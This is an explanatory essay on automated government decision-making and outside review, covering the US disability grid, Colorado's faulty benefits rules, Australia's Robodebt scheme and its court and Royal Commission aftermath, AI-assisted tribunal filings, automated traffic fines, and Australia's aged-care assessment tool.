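A worker who could no longer do her old job got disability benefits only if she also could not do any other kind of work that existed in the national economy. Before 1978, a vocational expert usually testified at the hearing about whether suitable jobs existed, and critics complained that these experts treated similar claimants differently. A table introduced that year, known as the grid, combined physical ability, age, education and work experience. An agency administrative law judge put the claimant in a category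 for each, and the grid determined whether she was disabled. One rule covered people approaching advanced age who could do light work, had limited schooling, could communicate in English and had done only unskilled jobs. It classified them as not disabled on the grounds that enough jobs existed for them.

Carmen Campbell, a 52-year-old former hotel maid with a bad back, lost her disability claim under a general rule about available jobs. A federal appeals court sided with her because the Social Security Administration had not named any specific jobs she could do, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). The agency had to determine what Campbell could still do from evidence at a hearing, but it could determine the number of jobs in the economy by rule because that number was the same in every case. The Court also considered the agency's workload. People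 had filed about 2.3 million disability claims in the 1981 fiscal year, and more than a quarter of a million required a hearing.

The ruling relied on two protections. The agency had adopted the grid as a regulation, through a rule-making process that let people test the grid's facts. The judge also could not apply the grid to a claimant it described inaccurately.

All nine justices accepted the grid, but two of them were unhappy with Campbell's hearing. Light work meant sometimes lifting 20 pounds. One doctor had written, without explanation, that she could return to "light-duty work", while another thought she could lift no more than 10 pounds. Campbell said several times that she could not lift things, but the judge never asked how much she could lift. She had no lawyer, and Justice Marshall noted that nobody told her what "light work" meant, although her whole claim depended on it. The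 agency later found her disabled from January 1981, after considering emotional problems that the first judge had not explored.

The grid took away the judge's choice about jobs and made the choice of category decisive. A careless hearing could do more damage than before, because little could be disputed once the judge had chosen "light work".

### Why agencies tie their own hands

The historian Theodore Porter's 1995 book *Trust in Numbers* explains why an agency would take the odd step of giving up its own room for judgment. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) summarises the argument: professions and agencies insist on impersonal rules when outsiders distrust them and are strong enough to attack them.

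His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. Early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, according to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of the book. In 1936 Congress required the expected benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs, and began spending far more on such projects. Electricity companies and railroads, which disliked competing with public dams and canals, sent people to congressional hearings to challenge the Corps's figures in detail. They rarely won, but the Corps found it much harder to defend its estimates as expert judgment.

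A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, caused even more trouble. It and the Corps both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California, and their methods of counting benefits gave contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight lasted more than a decade. After that, uniform methods seemed the only way to prevent another such fight. Porter writes that such methods give experts "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". People let experts take part in important decisions because the formula appears to determine the outcome.

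This fits the disability grid fairly well, because critics had attacked the vocational experts as inconsistent and congressional committees had been asking for firmer criteria since 1960. It fits Dutch student grants less well. Bovens and Zouridis describe rising numbers and the computers' technical requirements, but no comparable criticism of the office before it automated.

Sometimes a government removes discretion because it wants to automate. *The Role of Discretion in the Age of Automation*, a study of social work, reports that the Danish government planned to standardise laws and limit discretion where possible so that software could manage cases. Social workers' discretion was also under pressure from complaints that their judgments were subjective and random, so Porter's explanation may apply there too.

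### Colorado's wrong rules

The Supreme Court could accept the disability grid partly because the agency had adopted it in public. In *Technological Due Process*, the American law professor Danielle Citron (2008) pointed out that software usually gets no such public scrutiny. She argued that code mixes two kinds of government action that American law had kept apart, without the safeguards of either.

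The Denver landowner of 1915 had no right to a hearing on a general rule, but Congress later let the public comment on many rules before they took effect. Programmers may change a rule when they translate it into code, often without meaning to, and the public cannot comment on these changes because nobody announces them. Hearings also become less useful, because the claimant and the hearing officer may both be unable to tell which rule the program applied.

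Citron gives the example of a woman of sixty who loses her flat, spends two weeks at her sister's and then sleeps on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless despite the short stay with a relative, and this could increase her food stamps. But when a caseworker enters her details into the Colorado Benefits Management System, it classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have misunderstood what she said about her sister, or a programmer may have wrongly excluded anyone who stays with relatives. The system also included a question about whether a claimant was a "beggar", which had no basis in federal or state policy, and the answer could have caused the error. She needed a hearing if the facts were wrong, or a chance to comment if the system applied a new rule, but she cannot find out which happened.

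The woman is invented, but Colorado did introduce the system across the state in 2004, after a trial of only twenty days in a few counties. Citron found that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it between September 2004 and April 2007. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that no law authorised. That rule stayed in place for about two years, even though newspapers had reported it. Other rules wrongly refused Medicaid to pregnant women and food stamps to people with past drug problems. Some errors granted benefits wrongly, such as food stamps for students who did not work enough hours to qualify. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations.

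Caseworkers still reviewed and finalised these decisions, so Colorado had what Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy. When staff knew the program was wrong, they sometimes entered false data to get the right answer, and officials eventually published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. The caseworkers still had some power over the result, but they could use it only by falsifying the program's inputs.

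Citron took the figure of 900 from the state's own notes on corrections to the software. It is good evidence that programmers changed the law on a large scale, but it does not show how many people each error harmed, and she calls Colorado a worst case. Her worry about less dramatic systems is still reasonable, since an error that causes no scandal may never appear on a list of corrections.

Colorado's errors also differ from the Dutch reading of travel expenses, because no lawful use of discretion allowed the state to refuse those cancer patients. The programmers made mistakes, and they worked for a contractor whose job was to carry out policy. But programming errors and interpretations of the law both affect everyone in the same position at once, and an outsider who sees only the result may not be able to tell an error from a policy.

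Software can also affect policy before anyone writes the code. Citron cites a legal-services worker in Massachusetts who said that technology specialists had talked officials out of benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. Checking the code for errors would not reveal this influence, because it affected which policies officials chose.

### Dutch inspectors and their software

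Lipsky thought street-level work needed human judgment "that cannot be programmed and which machines cannot substitute". Many later researchers have instead assumed that software takes away officials' discretion and so changes how they treat people. De Boer and Raaphorst (2021) tested this assumption in *Automation and discretion* by surveying inspectors from the Dutch food and product safety authority, who visit places such as slaughterhouses, restaurants and farms.

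In 2018 the authority began introducing a system called INSPECT. Inspectors entered what they had seen, and the system produced a verdict, which could include a fine. They needed a supervisor's permission to depart from that verdict. Of the 549 inspectors who completed the survey that autumn, 82 were using INSPECT.

De Boer and Raaphorst measured three aspects of an inspector's style. A legal style means applying rules strictly and stressing penalties. Facilitation means explaining the rules and considering the circumstances. Accommodation means considering the opinions of others, such as fellow inspectors. The coefficients below show how strongly each outcome was associated with using INSPECT, where zero means no link and one means a perfect link. The p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least that strong if none existed.

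| Outcome | Prediction for INSPECT users | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived discretion | Lower | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| Legal style | Higher | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Facilitation | Lower | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Accommodation | Lower | 0.11 | 0.06 |

INSPECT users felt they had slightly less discretion and were slightly more legalistic, as predicted. But they were also more accommodating, the opposite of what was predicted. Feeling that they had less discretion did not explain either difference in style. De Boer and Raaphorst suggest that the software may steer inspectors directly, through the fields they fill in, whether or not they feel constrained.

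These effects are weak, and only the one for legal style is significant at the 5 per cent level. The survey was conducted at one point in time, so it cannot show that INSPECT caused anything. It measured perceived discretion with one statement, that working with the authority's intervention policy "feels like a harness in which I cannot easily move". That statement does not mention the software. The inspectors had also had little time to get used to INSPECT, which the minister cancelled in April 2019 because of its cost and poor management.

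The survey therefore only slightly supports the idea that officials lose discretion, and it did not cover whether the designers gained any. An inspector can also lose discretion without noticing, for example if the system never shows the option she would have chosen.

Other research is mixed. Busch and Henriksen's *Digital discretion* reviewed 44 articles and concluded that software can strengthen ethical and democratic values in public services while weakening professional and relational ones. Another article with the same main title, by Ranerup and colleagues, describes a Norwegian court where technology did not unduly influence discretion, partly because the cases were socially complex. The decision factories that Bovens and Zouridis had in mind did not include courts, so the court finding shows a limit of their thesis more than it refutes it.

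### Trained models and language-model agents

Somebody wrote the rules in all these systems, even if nobody can find them any more. A machine-learning system, such as the one that helps value Danish property, works from patterns in data instead. By 2020, the Dutch tax authority had announced that data analysis would replace its written rules for picking out suspicious returns.

If the Dutch grants office had trained a model on its officials' old decisions, and girls had usually received less, the model would probably have learned to give them less, even though no programmer had written a rule about sewing. Deleting the applicant's sex from the records might not help if the name of a girls' school revealed it. The developers would still have had discretion, but of a different kind, in choosing which past decisions to copy, what result to predict and which errors to tolerate. None of these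 choices looks like interpreting a statute, so a lawyer comparing the code with the Student Finance Act could easily miss them.

A trained model would also be harder to check. Citron could list Colorado's errors because each was a separate rule that someone had corrected. The model has no such list of rules, so testers would have to run many invented applicants through it, changing one detail at a time, and work out from the results how it treats people.

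A language-model agent would in some ways be closer than a fixed program to the old street-level official. Dutch grants officials sometimes had to decide whether a student's parents were "unwilling to pay". A fixed program needs a definition of that phrase, but an agent could read the student's letter about a family quarrel and judge that case individually, considering facts that no form covered.

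However, the way the agent applied "unwilling" would depend partly on its training, which a supplier may have carried out for quite different purposes. If the supplier replaced the model, students with the same kind of letter could start getting different answers, with no change in the law or in the agency's instructions. The agency could regain control by defining "unwilling" precisely, but it would then be doing the same work as the designers of the older systems, and would lose some of the flexibility that made the agent attractive.

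## Why does outside review fall behind when decisions are automated?

Software lets an agency decide many more cases without hiring many more officials, but a tribunal still needs somebody to read each file and hear each appeal. The number of decisions can therefore grow much faster than the number of appeals a tribunal can handle. A mistake in the software also affects everyone in the same position, and each of them normally has to challenge it separately.

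### A model of errors and appeals

Suppose an agency makes N decisions a year and gets a share e of them wrong. People contest a share c of the wrong decisions, and the tribunal can hear K cases a year. The tribunal then corrects at most min(K, N × e × c) errors a year, which is the smaller of the number of cases it can hear and the number of wrong decisions people contest.

The table uses invented rates. The agency goes from 20,000 decisions a year to 20,000 a week, and its new software cuts the error rate to a fifth of what it was, while nothing changes at the tribunal.

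| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year (N) | 20,000 | 1,040,000 |
| Error rate (e) | 10% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions | 2,000 | 20,800 |
| Wrong decisions that people contest (c = 20%) | 400 | 4,160 |
| Tribunal capacity (K) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors corrected | 400 | 1,000 |
| Errors left standing | 1,600 | 19,800 |
| Risk of an uncorrected error, per decision | 8% | 1.9% |

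A person who receives a decision is now about three-quarters less likely to be left with a wrong one, but twelve times as many people are left with wrong decisions. The share of decisions that reach the tribunal (the review rate) has dropped from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

The lower risk is misleading if the agency used to leave most of these people alone. Suppose the decisions are debt notices, and only 20,000 of the 1,040,000 people got one before automation. Across the whole group, automation has raised the chance of having an uncorrected wrong debt from about 0.15 per cent to 1.9 per cent.

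Even with unlimited capacity, the tribunal would correct only 4,160 errors, and the other 16,640 would remain because nobody contested them.

Among other things, the model leaves out appeals against correct decisions and tribunals' own mistakes. Its main limitation is that it counts corrections one at a time. In a test case, a court or tribunal rules on a point that many decisions share, and the ruling can correct all of them, including those that nobody contested. Automation should make test cases more powerful because a program applies the same rule to everybody, but Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for about four years before a test case ended it.

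### How Robodebt worked

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. The amount a person could receive depended on what they earned each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, compared the earnings people had declared with annual figures that employers had given the tax office.

The department had made such comparisons for years. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later described the older method in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Each year, staff picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files. An officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if that did not explain the difference, asked the employer for details of each payment.

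Under Robodebt, software did most of this work and skipped the checks. It divided the employer's total evenly across the period the employer had given, often a whole year, and treated the result as the person's real fortnightly income. For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight and claim nothing for half the year, then earn nothing and live on benefits for the other half. Averaging gives her A$500 in every fortnight, so she seems to have worked while on benefits and to owe money, even though she declared everything correctly. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the Commission, explained on Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

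The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Officers had previously gathered evidence on whether a debt existed, but now the person had to show that it did not. Some of the earnings dated back five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since closed. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

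Trials in 2015 had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact. If somebody did not reply, the software averaged their income and raised a debt, to which the department could add a 10 per cent penalty. Replying could lead to the same result, because some people logged on and confirmed a correct annual total without being warned that the system would average it. By late January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

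Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, compares about 20,000 manually calculated debts a year with 20,000 automated debts a week. In its overview, the Commission more carefully describes the yearly figure as files that staff reviewed and the weekly figure as notifications, not all of which led to debts. At 20,000 debts a week, the scheme would have produced over three million in three years, but Carney puts its total at 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the number of people lower, at about 433,000. By any of these counts, the department was pursuing far more people than its officers could have investigated.

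### One debt in 2,000

People could take a Robodebt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal for merits review. Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, estimates that one in 2,000 Robodebts reached it, which implies about 400 cases.

Finding the tribunal cases took a lot of work because the department had not labelled which ones involved Robodebt. People had to open the files by hand and look for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings. They could not do this for the department's internal reviews, so nobody knows how many people complained, lost inside the department and gave up. The search may also have missed some tribunal cases, but even if it missed nine out of ten, only one debt in 200 would have reached the tribunal.

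Robodebt cases made up about 1 per cent of the tribunal's first-level social security work, so they did not overload it. In the model's terms, K hardly mattered and c was tiny, while e was close to 100 per cent because averaging alone could not prove any of the debts.

The tribunal's capacity would have mattered if more people had appealed. Appeals against 5 per cent of the debts would have brought it about 40,000 cases, or 10,000 a year. For comparison, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) records 9,068 cases against Services Australia, the department's successor, in the eleven months to May 2024.

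In migration cases, the tribunal's capacity did run out. In the same eleven months, people brought 26,915 cases against the Department of Home Affairs. The tribunal finished 22,049, and 59,949 were waiting. The median case took 127 weeks, compared with 16 weeks for cases involving Services Australia. These figures do not show that automation caused the queue, since a tribunal can fall behind for other reasons.

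### Why early tribunal rulings did not stop the scheme

People who reached the tribunal often won. Carney counts about 210 first-level rulings against Robodebt debts. Tribunal members correctly explained that an average could not show what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department complied with each ruling in the individual case, usually by finding other evidence of income, but kept averaging everyone else's income.

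It could do this quietly because the tribunal heard first-level cases in private and did not publish the decisions. The department could have appealed rulings it disagreed with to the tribunal's second level, which would have made the cases public, but it never did. The welfare recipients had won and had no reason to appeal, so the department controlled whether outsiders learned of the rulings. Carney, citing the Commission, is convinced that it kept them private on purpose. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, quotes the Commission's finding that the policy department, Social Services, "was shielded from the adverse publicity" that would have followed.

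Some officials may not have known about the rulings. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews, admitted to the Commission that she had never read an important 2017 ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The Commission found that neither department had a system for reviewing the tribunal's decisions and sending important ones to senior staff. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman looked at four agencies in 2024, most still had no agency-wide approach to learning from the tribunal's decisions, and agencies sometimes left tribunal cases to fairly junior lawyers.

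But ignorance cannot explain everything. Lawyers at Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging might not fit the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year avoided the problem by leaving out averaging and stating that no legislation was needed. In 2018 a tribunal member's ruling, which relied on an article by Carney, finally prompted Social Services to ask an outside law firm for advice. The firm advised in an August draft that the law did not allow this kind of averaging. The department never had the advice finalised and did not act on it.

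The Ombudsman did no better when the office investigated in early 2017 and asked whether the scheme was legal. Social Services supplied a new opinion in favour of averaging and, when pressed, handed over the 2014 advice with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman was not fully convinced but left the legal question out of the published report, which said that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. The investigation would have met most of Bovens's definition of accountability, since an outside body asked the right questions. But officials did not answer honestly, and the Ombudsman did not press the point in public.

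### How the courts ended it

In 2019, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato applied to the Federal Court for judicial review of their debts. In March, government lawyers advised the department that averaging could not establish a debt in Masterton's case. The department recalculated her debt as zero rather than argue the point and get a ruling, hoping this would end the case. The same tactic had worked in the tribunal for years.

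However, the government's lawyers also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser. In September the Solicitor-General confirmed that averaged income could not prove a debt without evidence that the person's earnings had been steady. The government then settled Amato's case and agreed to a declaration that averaged income alone was not enough, which the court made on 27 November 2019. Eight days earlier, a minister had announced that the department would stop raising debts on that basis.

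Amato's case led the government to agree in 2020 to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel the averaged debts that others had not yet paid. The 210 tribunal rulings had not achieved this. The model in the table therefore underestimates what a single case can do, although most of the people refunded had waited years. By contrast, Carney notes that in 1977 Australia's highest court ruled within months on a challenge over unemployment payments for school leavers.

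The court could end Robodebt because the scheme was unlawful. Carney doubts that, under the old arrangements, anything short of a change of government would have stopped a similarly flawed program that Parliament had authorised, or one that made factual mistakes. A test case is also little use if the errors differ from person to person. A ruling that a system mixed up one man's employers, for example, would not help a woman whose child the system failed to record.

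Agencies may also resist a public ruling. In August 2024 a senior panel of the tribunal found that Social Services had been assigning earnings to the wrong fortnights, a separate problem from Robodebt. The department paused recovery of the affected debts. But according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, it then announced that it would review them using its own interpretation of the law rather than the tribunal's.

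### What the Royal Commission and the second settlement added

People whose debts had been calculated by income averaging began a class action in November 2019, and the government settled it for about A$112 million. At that point nobody outside government knew how much officials had known. The Royal Commission sat from August 2022 to July 2023 and obtained more than 958,000 documents. Its report described dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and found that the Ombudsman and the tribunal had not hindered the scheme at all.

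The documents made a new claim of misfeasance in public office possible. This requires proof that officials knew or did not care that they were acting unlawfully, and that they knew people were likely to suffer or were reckless about that risk. Two members of the class action sought to reopen the settlement on this basis. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation, and Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026.

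The parties settled, so no court decided whether officials had committed misfeasance. But Beach thought the case was stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems were already apparent, and called continuing the scheme "clearly disreputable". The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. Beach wrote that there were many documented cases.

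Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people registered for a share of the money. Many can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, and others will have their losses assessed individually. The administrators expect to finish in July 2028, nearly twelve years after the online system began sending notices in large numbers. Parliament has replaced the tribunal and given its successor the power to publish rulings like those the department ignored.

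### The burden of appealing

Few people appealed their Robodebt debts, even though the debts were so weak. Carney attributes this mainly to what researchers call administrative burden, meaning the effort of learning about a procedure, complying with it and coping with the stress. The burden started with the notice, which did not explain how the department had calculated the debt. People who did not know that the department had used an average would have found it hard to challenge the calculation.

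A person who objected then had to go through two internal reviews. The original decision-maker looked at the case again, a step the department had added. A specially authorised officer then conducted the review that the law required. The department allowed 49 days for reviews, and some took much longer. The tribunal was free for social security cases, but someone worried about rent might well have given up or agreed to pay before reaching it.

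Appealing is hardest for people with little money, poor health or no experience of dealing with officials, so the number of appeals is a bad guide to the number of mistakes. If an agency had received few complaints about Robodebt, it could have concluded that most people accepted their debts, when many had moved house and never seen the letter.

An appeal normally requires a formal decision, and Carney reports that the department deliberately refused or delayed making one for some people. A person could argue with Centrelink about a debt for months without gaining the right to outside review. Legislatures can also narrow that right, as recent Australian laws on aged-care and disability funding have done.

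### When is a computer's letter a decision?

An Australian tax case made the need for a formal decision more awkward. Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$822,000 in tax and about A$344,000 in interest, and asked it to waive the interest. In December 2014 an officer used a bulk template to send him a letter accepting a lump sum of A$839,115.43. According to the letter, this included the estimated interest. The officer could not change the template's wording or calculation, as Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required* explains. The tax office later told Pintarich that the letter was a mistake and he owed more interest.

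Pintarich appealed to the Federal Court to hold the tax office to its letter in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Kerr, Moshinsky and Derrington, 2018). Two of the three judges ruled against him. They held that, whatever the letter said, there was no decision to waive the interest because nobody had gone through a mental process of making one. Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision had to keep up with the technology agencies use to make decisions. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018).

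The ruling looked troubling for automated administration because no official reaches a conclusion in a fully automated system. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, wrote that the ruling raised questions about whether established legal doctrines still suit the digital age. If a computer's output is not a decision, an agency could disown a favourable letter, as the tax office did, and a person who received an unfavourable one might have no decision to challenge in a tribunal.

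The practical effect is probably smaller than this suggests. Some statutes, including Australia's social security law, treat a computer's output as an official's decision. The reasoning can also work against the agency, which may have no power to collect the money if it has made no decision. But a person with an unexpected debt would usually need a lawyer to make that argument.

It is also hard to say which outputs should count as decisions. In 1990 the High Court generally limited the word "decision" to the final outcome of a process. Carney would widen it to include a questionnaire that sorts jobseekers into different levels of support, because a bad result makes it harder for them to meet the conditions for payment. He would exclude software that only picks people for a fraud investigation, which he compares to an investigator choosing which file to open first. The comparison is less convincing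 if the software's choice triggers an automatic demand for information. Robodebt's notices imposed a burden on people, such as finding five-year-old payslips, before there was any debt.

### What happens when people use AI to appeal?

AI could reduce much of this burden. A chatbot can explain a notice, suggest an argument and draft an appeal in a few minutes, so the share of wrong decisions that people contest may rise sharply. The best evidence from Australia comes from the Fair Work Commission, a tribunal that hears workers' claims against employers. It does not review agencies' decisions, but its experience shows what can happen to a tribunal when claims become easy to write.

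Before 2023 the Fair Work Commission received just over 30,000 applications a year. It received 44,075 in the financial year 2024–25 and projected 50,000 to 55,000 for 2025–26, according to APSCo's *The impact of Generative AI on the Fair Work Commission*. In February 2026 its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, said its total workload would soon have risen by more than 70 per cent in three years. He said "the only reasonable inference" was that AI tools were the main cause, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. The first clue was the number of applications containing language typical of AI.

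Hatcher also tried it himself, telling ChatGPT that he had lost his job and giving it a few basic facts. Dynamic Business reports that in under ten minutes he had an application ready to file, a largely invented witness statement, and advice that he might get between A$15,000 and A$40,000.

His explanation is plausible because the rise came as these tools spread, but it is an inference, and he gave no count of applicants who had used AI. According to the tribunal's guidance, quoted by Wolters Kluwer (2026), AI lowers the "administrative, cognitive and emotional barriers" that used to make some people give up before applying. Carney blames much the same barriers for the lack of Robodebt appeals. Some of the new applicants therefore probably have good claims that they would once have dropped.

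More appeals lead to more corrections only if the tribunal has room for them. Suppose AI raises the share of wrong decisions that people contest from 20 to 60 per cent. Before automation, the agency in the table made 2,000 wrong decisions a year. People would contest 1,200 of them, and the tribunal could correct 1,000, up from 400. After automation, people would contest 12,480, but the tribunal would still correct only 1,000 because it was already full at the 20 per cent rate.

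The tribunal could correct even fewer errors if AI also led one in a hundred people with correct decisions to appeal. The automated agency would then face another 10,192 cases. If the tribunal heard cases in the order they arrived, it would spend nearly half its hearings on decisions that were right and would correct only about 550 errors.

The tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals could have handled more of them, so AI might have helped many people there. That help would not necessarily have ended the scheme, because the department was already ignoring rulings against it. A chatbot could not have cited those rulings because they were unpublished.

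The Fair Work Commission has responded partly by trying to handle cases faster. According to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*, senior staff are trying to settle some disputes informally and early, and the tribunal has considered using an AI voice agent to sort helpline calls. It also planned to add a section on AI use to all its forms, which should show more clearly how much AI contributes to the increase in workload.

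Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for a case there has had to disclose that use, check the AI's output and make certain declarations. Breaking these rules can have serious consequences, according to *Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026). The rules apply to employers and their representatives as well as to workers. They should discourage invented witness statements, but they may also deter some people with good claims, because checking a legal argument is much harder without a lawyer.

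## How do laws take automated decisions out of the hands of judges and tribunals?

The way a law is written can leave an appeal with little effect, even when tribunals have room for more cases and people are willing to appeal. A legislature can replace a court hearing with a penalty that an agency issues and that becomes final unless the person objects. The Netherlands and France have done this for minor offences, and England has passed a law to go further. A legislature can also keep the right of appeal but set the decision formula in law, so that a tribunal can correct the facts that go into the formula but has to accept the result. Australia now does this with home care for older people and plans to do it with disability funding.

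### Dutch and French traffic fines

Until 1990, when a Dutch motorist ignored a speeding ticket, the prosecutor had to take the case to a criminal court, and there were far too many such cases. Under the Mulder Act of 1989, a minor traffic fine stands unless the motorist appeals within six weeks, first to the public prosecutor and then to a judge. A camera photographs the number plate, software finds the registered keeper, and a central agency sends the fine. The keeper normally has to pay even if somebody else was driving.

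The Act is still in force and produces roughly seven to nine million fines a year. Motorists appeal against about one in twenty, and only some of those appeals reach a judge, who can cancel the fine or reduce it because of the motorist's circumstances. In 2004, the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint from a Dutch vehicle keeper, Mr Falk, who said he had not been driving. The Court accepted the rule partly because he could put his defence to a judge with full powers.

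France began automating its speeding penalties in 2003, and its cameras now lead to more than ten million notices a year. Only a small minority of people contest them. To do so, a car's registered keeper usually has to pay a deposit first, unless the car was stolen or the keeper names another driver. The objection then goes to a prosecution official, who can drop the case, send it to a judge or reject the objection as inadmissible. In 2012, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in three cases, including *Célice v. France*, that such officials had wrongly denied drivers a hearing before a judge.

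France later used the same method for more serious offences. A 2016 law allowed fixed fines for some crimes that had previously needed a prosecutor's decision or a court, starting with driving without a licence or insurance. Since 2020, police nationwide have been able to issue a €200 fine for drug use. An officer enters the offence on a device, a national centre sends the notice, and the fine goes on the person's criminal record. Police issued well over 100,000 of these fines in 2022, and Parliament added more offences in 2023. That year France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, recommended abolishing fixed fines for crimes, partly because people who receive them face obstacles to reaching a judge.

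Removing the hearing matters more for drug use than for speeding. A camera can measure a car's speed fairly reliably, but a police officer's account of what somebody had in a pocket is much easier to dispute.

### Automatic convictions in England

The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 would let adults in England and Wales who are charged with certain minor offences plead guilty online. Software would then record the conviction and impose a fine set in advance, with no magistrate involved. The government proposed to start with three offences: travelling on a train without a ticket, travelling on a tram without a ticket, and fishing without a licence. A magistrates' court could later set aside an unjust conviction.

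Three years after the Act passed, ministers had not yet brought this part of it into force, so it had produced no convictions. Under it, anyone who disputed the charge would still go to court. The main risk is that people plead guilty because it is quick, without realising they have a defence.

Defendants in England's fast procedure for minor cases already have little contact with a judge. Since 2015, a single magistrate has been able to decide these cases from written papers, with advice from a lawyer. The procedure handles about three-quarters of a million cases a year, and most defendants never reply to the notice. In 2024, the chief magistrate declared tens of thousands of rail-fare convictions void because train companies had used the procedure for offences it did not cover. A magistrate was responsible for each conviction, so removing the software would not have prevented the error.

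### What Australia's aged-care tool computes

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool determines how much help at home the government will fund for an older person. An assessor visits the person and records answers in the tool, using whichever of 11 standard clinical tests apply. One algorithm then places the person in a funding class, such as level 3 or 4 of the Support at Home programme, and another determines how urgently they need the help.

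The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, describes the three layers of the funding algorithm. The first layer assesses what the person can do, such as washing or walking, and the second assesses how well their needs are already being met. The third adjusts for "compounding factors" that make the person's situation harder than that of others with similar scores. Legal rules set out the first two layers, but not the regression equations that put a number on each factor in the third.

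Before November 2025, the assessor or the approving official had more discretion to override the tool's result. On 31 October, the department issued a new manual that limited overrides to a few situations, such as end-of-life care, short-term restorative care and moving into a care home. From the next day, an assessor recommending continuing help at home had to accept the tool's result. The department also said it would monitor overrides and contact organisations that used them too freely.

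It described the new manual as a clarification based on legal advice. The new rules listed the criteria for each funding class and did not allow a class other than the one the criteria gave. But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate hearing was told the government had decided to remove the override before its 2024–25 budget, and so before the manual.

### What a reviewer can still correct

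The tool converts an assessor's answers into a funding class. An older person who disagrees with the result can ask the department to review it. The reviewer can correct wrong answers and check that the department applied the tool properly, but cannot decide that the resulting class is too low for this person and choose a higher one.

Suppose Maria, an 84-year-old claimant, relies on her husband to help her out of bed. The assessor records that he does this every day, but he hurt his back last month and can no longer lift her. The reviewer can correct this answer and run the tool again. Now suppose he can still lift her but is developing dementia and sometimes leaves the stove on. If the tool has no question that covers this danger, Maria's funding can be too low even if every answer is accurate. A good assessor would notice the problem but could not raise her class.

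The same limit applies when a tribunal reviews the case, because merits review normally gives the tribunal only the powers that the original official had. If Parliament removes a choice from the official, it also removes that choice from the tribunal, even if the law doesn't mention the tribunal.

Reviews still changed many decisions. Aged Care Guide lists 541 outcomes. People withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers ruled on the remaining 224 decisions, confirming 92 and changing or cancelling 132 (59 per cent). They presumably made most of these changes by correcting answers, since the rules left little else to correct. People who persist with a review probably have stronger cases than most, so the figure does not measure how often the tool is wrong overall.

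Requests for review rose sharply. David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by an opposition politician, reports that officials told the Senate of 989 requests in five months, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. There were more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so fewer than one in a thousand led to a request. If the tool was handling half a million assessments a year during the five months, as the minister later expected for 2026, the rate rose to about one in 200. Some of the increase may reflect confusion about a new programme, but assessors who could once fix a bad result themselves now had to tell the person to ask for a review.

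### The Ombudsman's findings and the department's defence

In October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the tool unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman concluded that public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers led to a result. The department had also failed to follow two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry, one to explain automated decisions and make their rules public, and another to have a body audit such decisions.

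The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be right, because a specialist can check regression equations fairly easily, but only with access to them. The department published more about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, though the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outsiders could reproduce its results.

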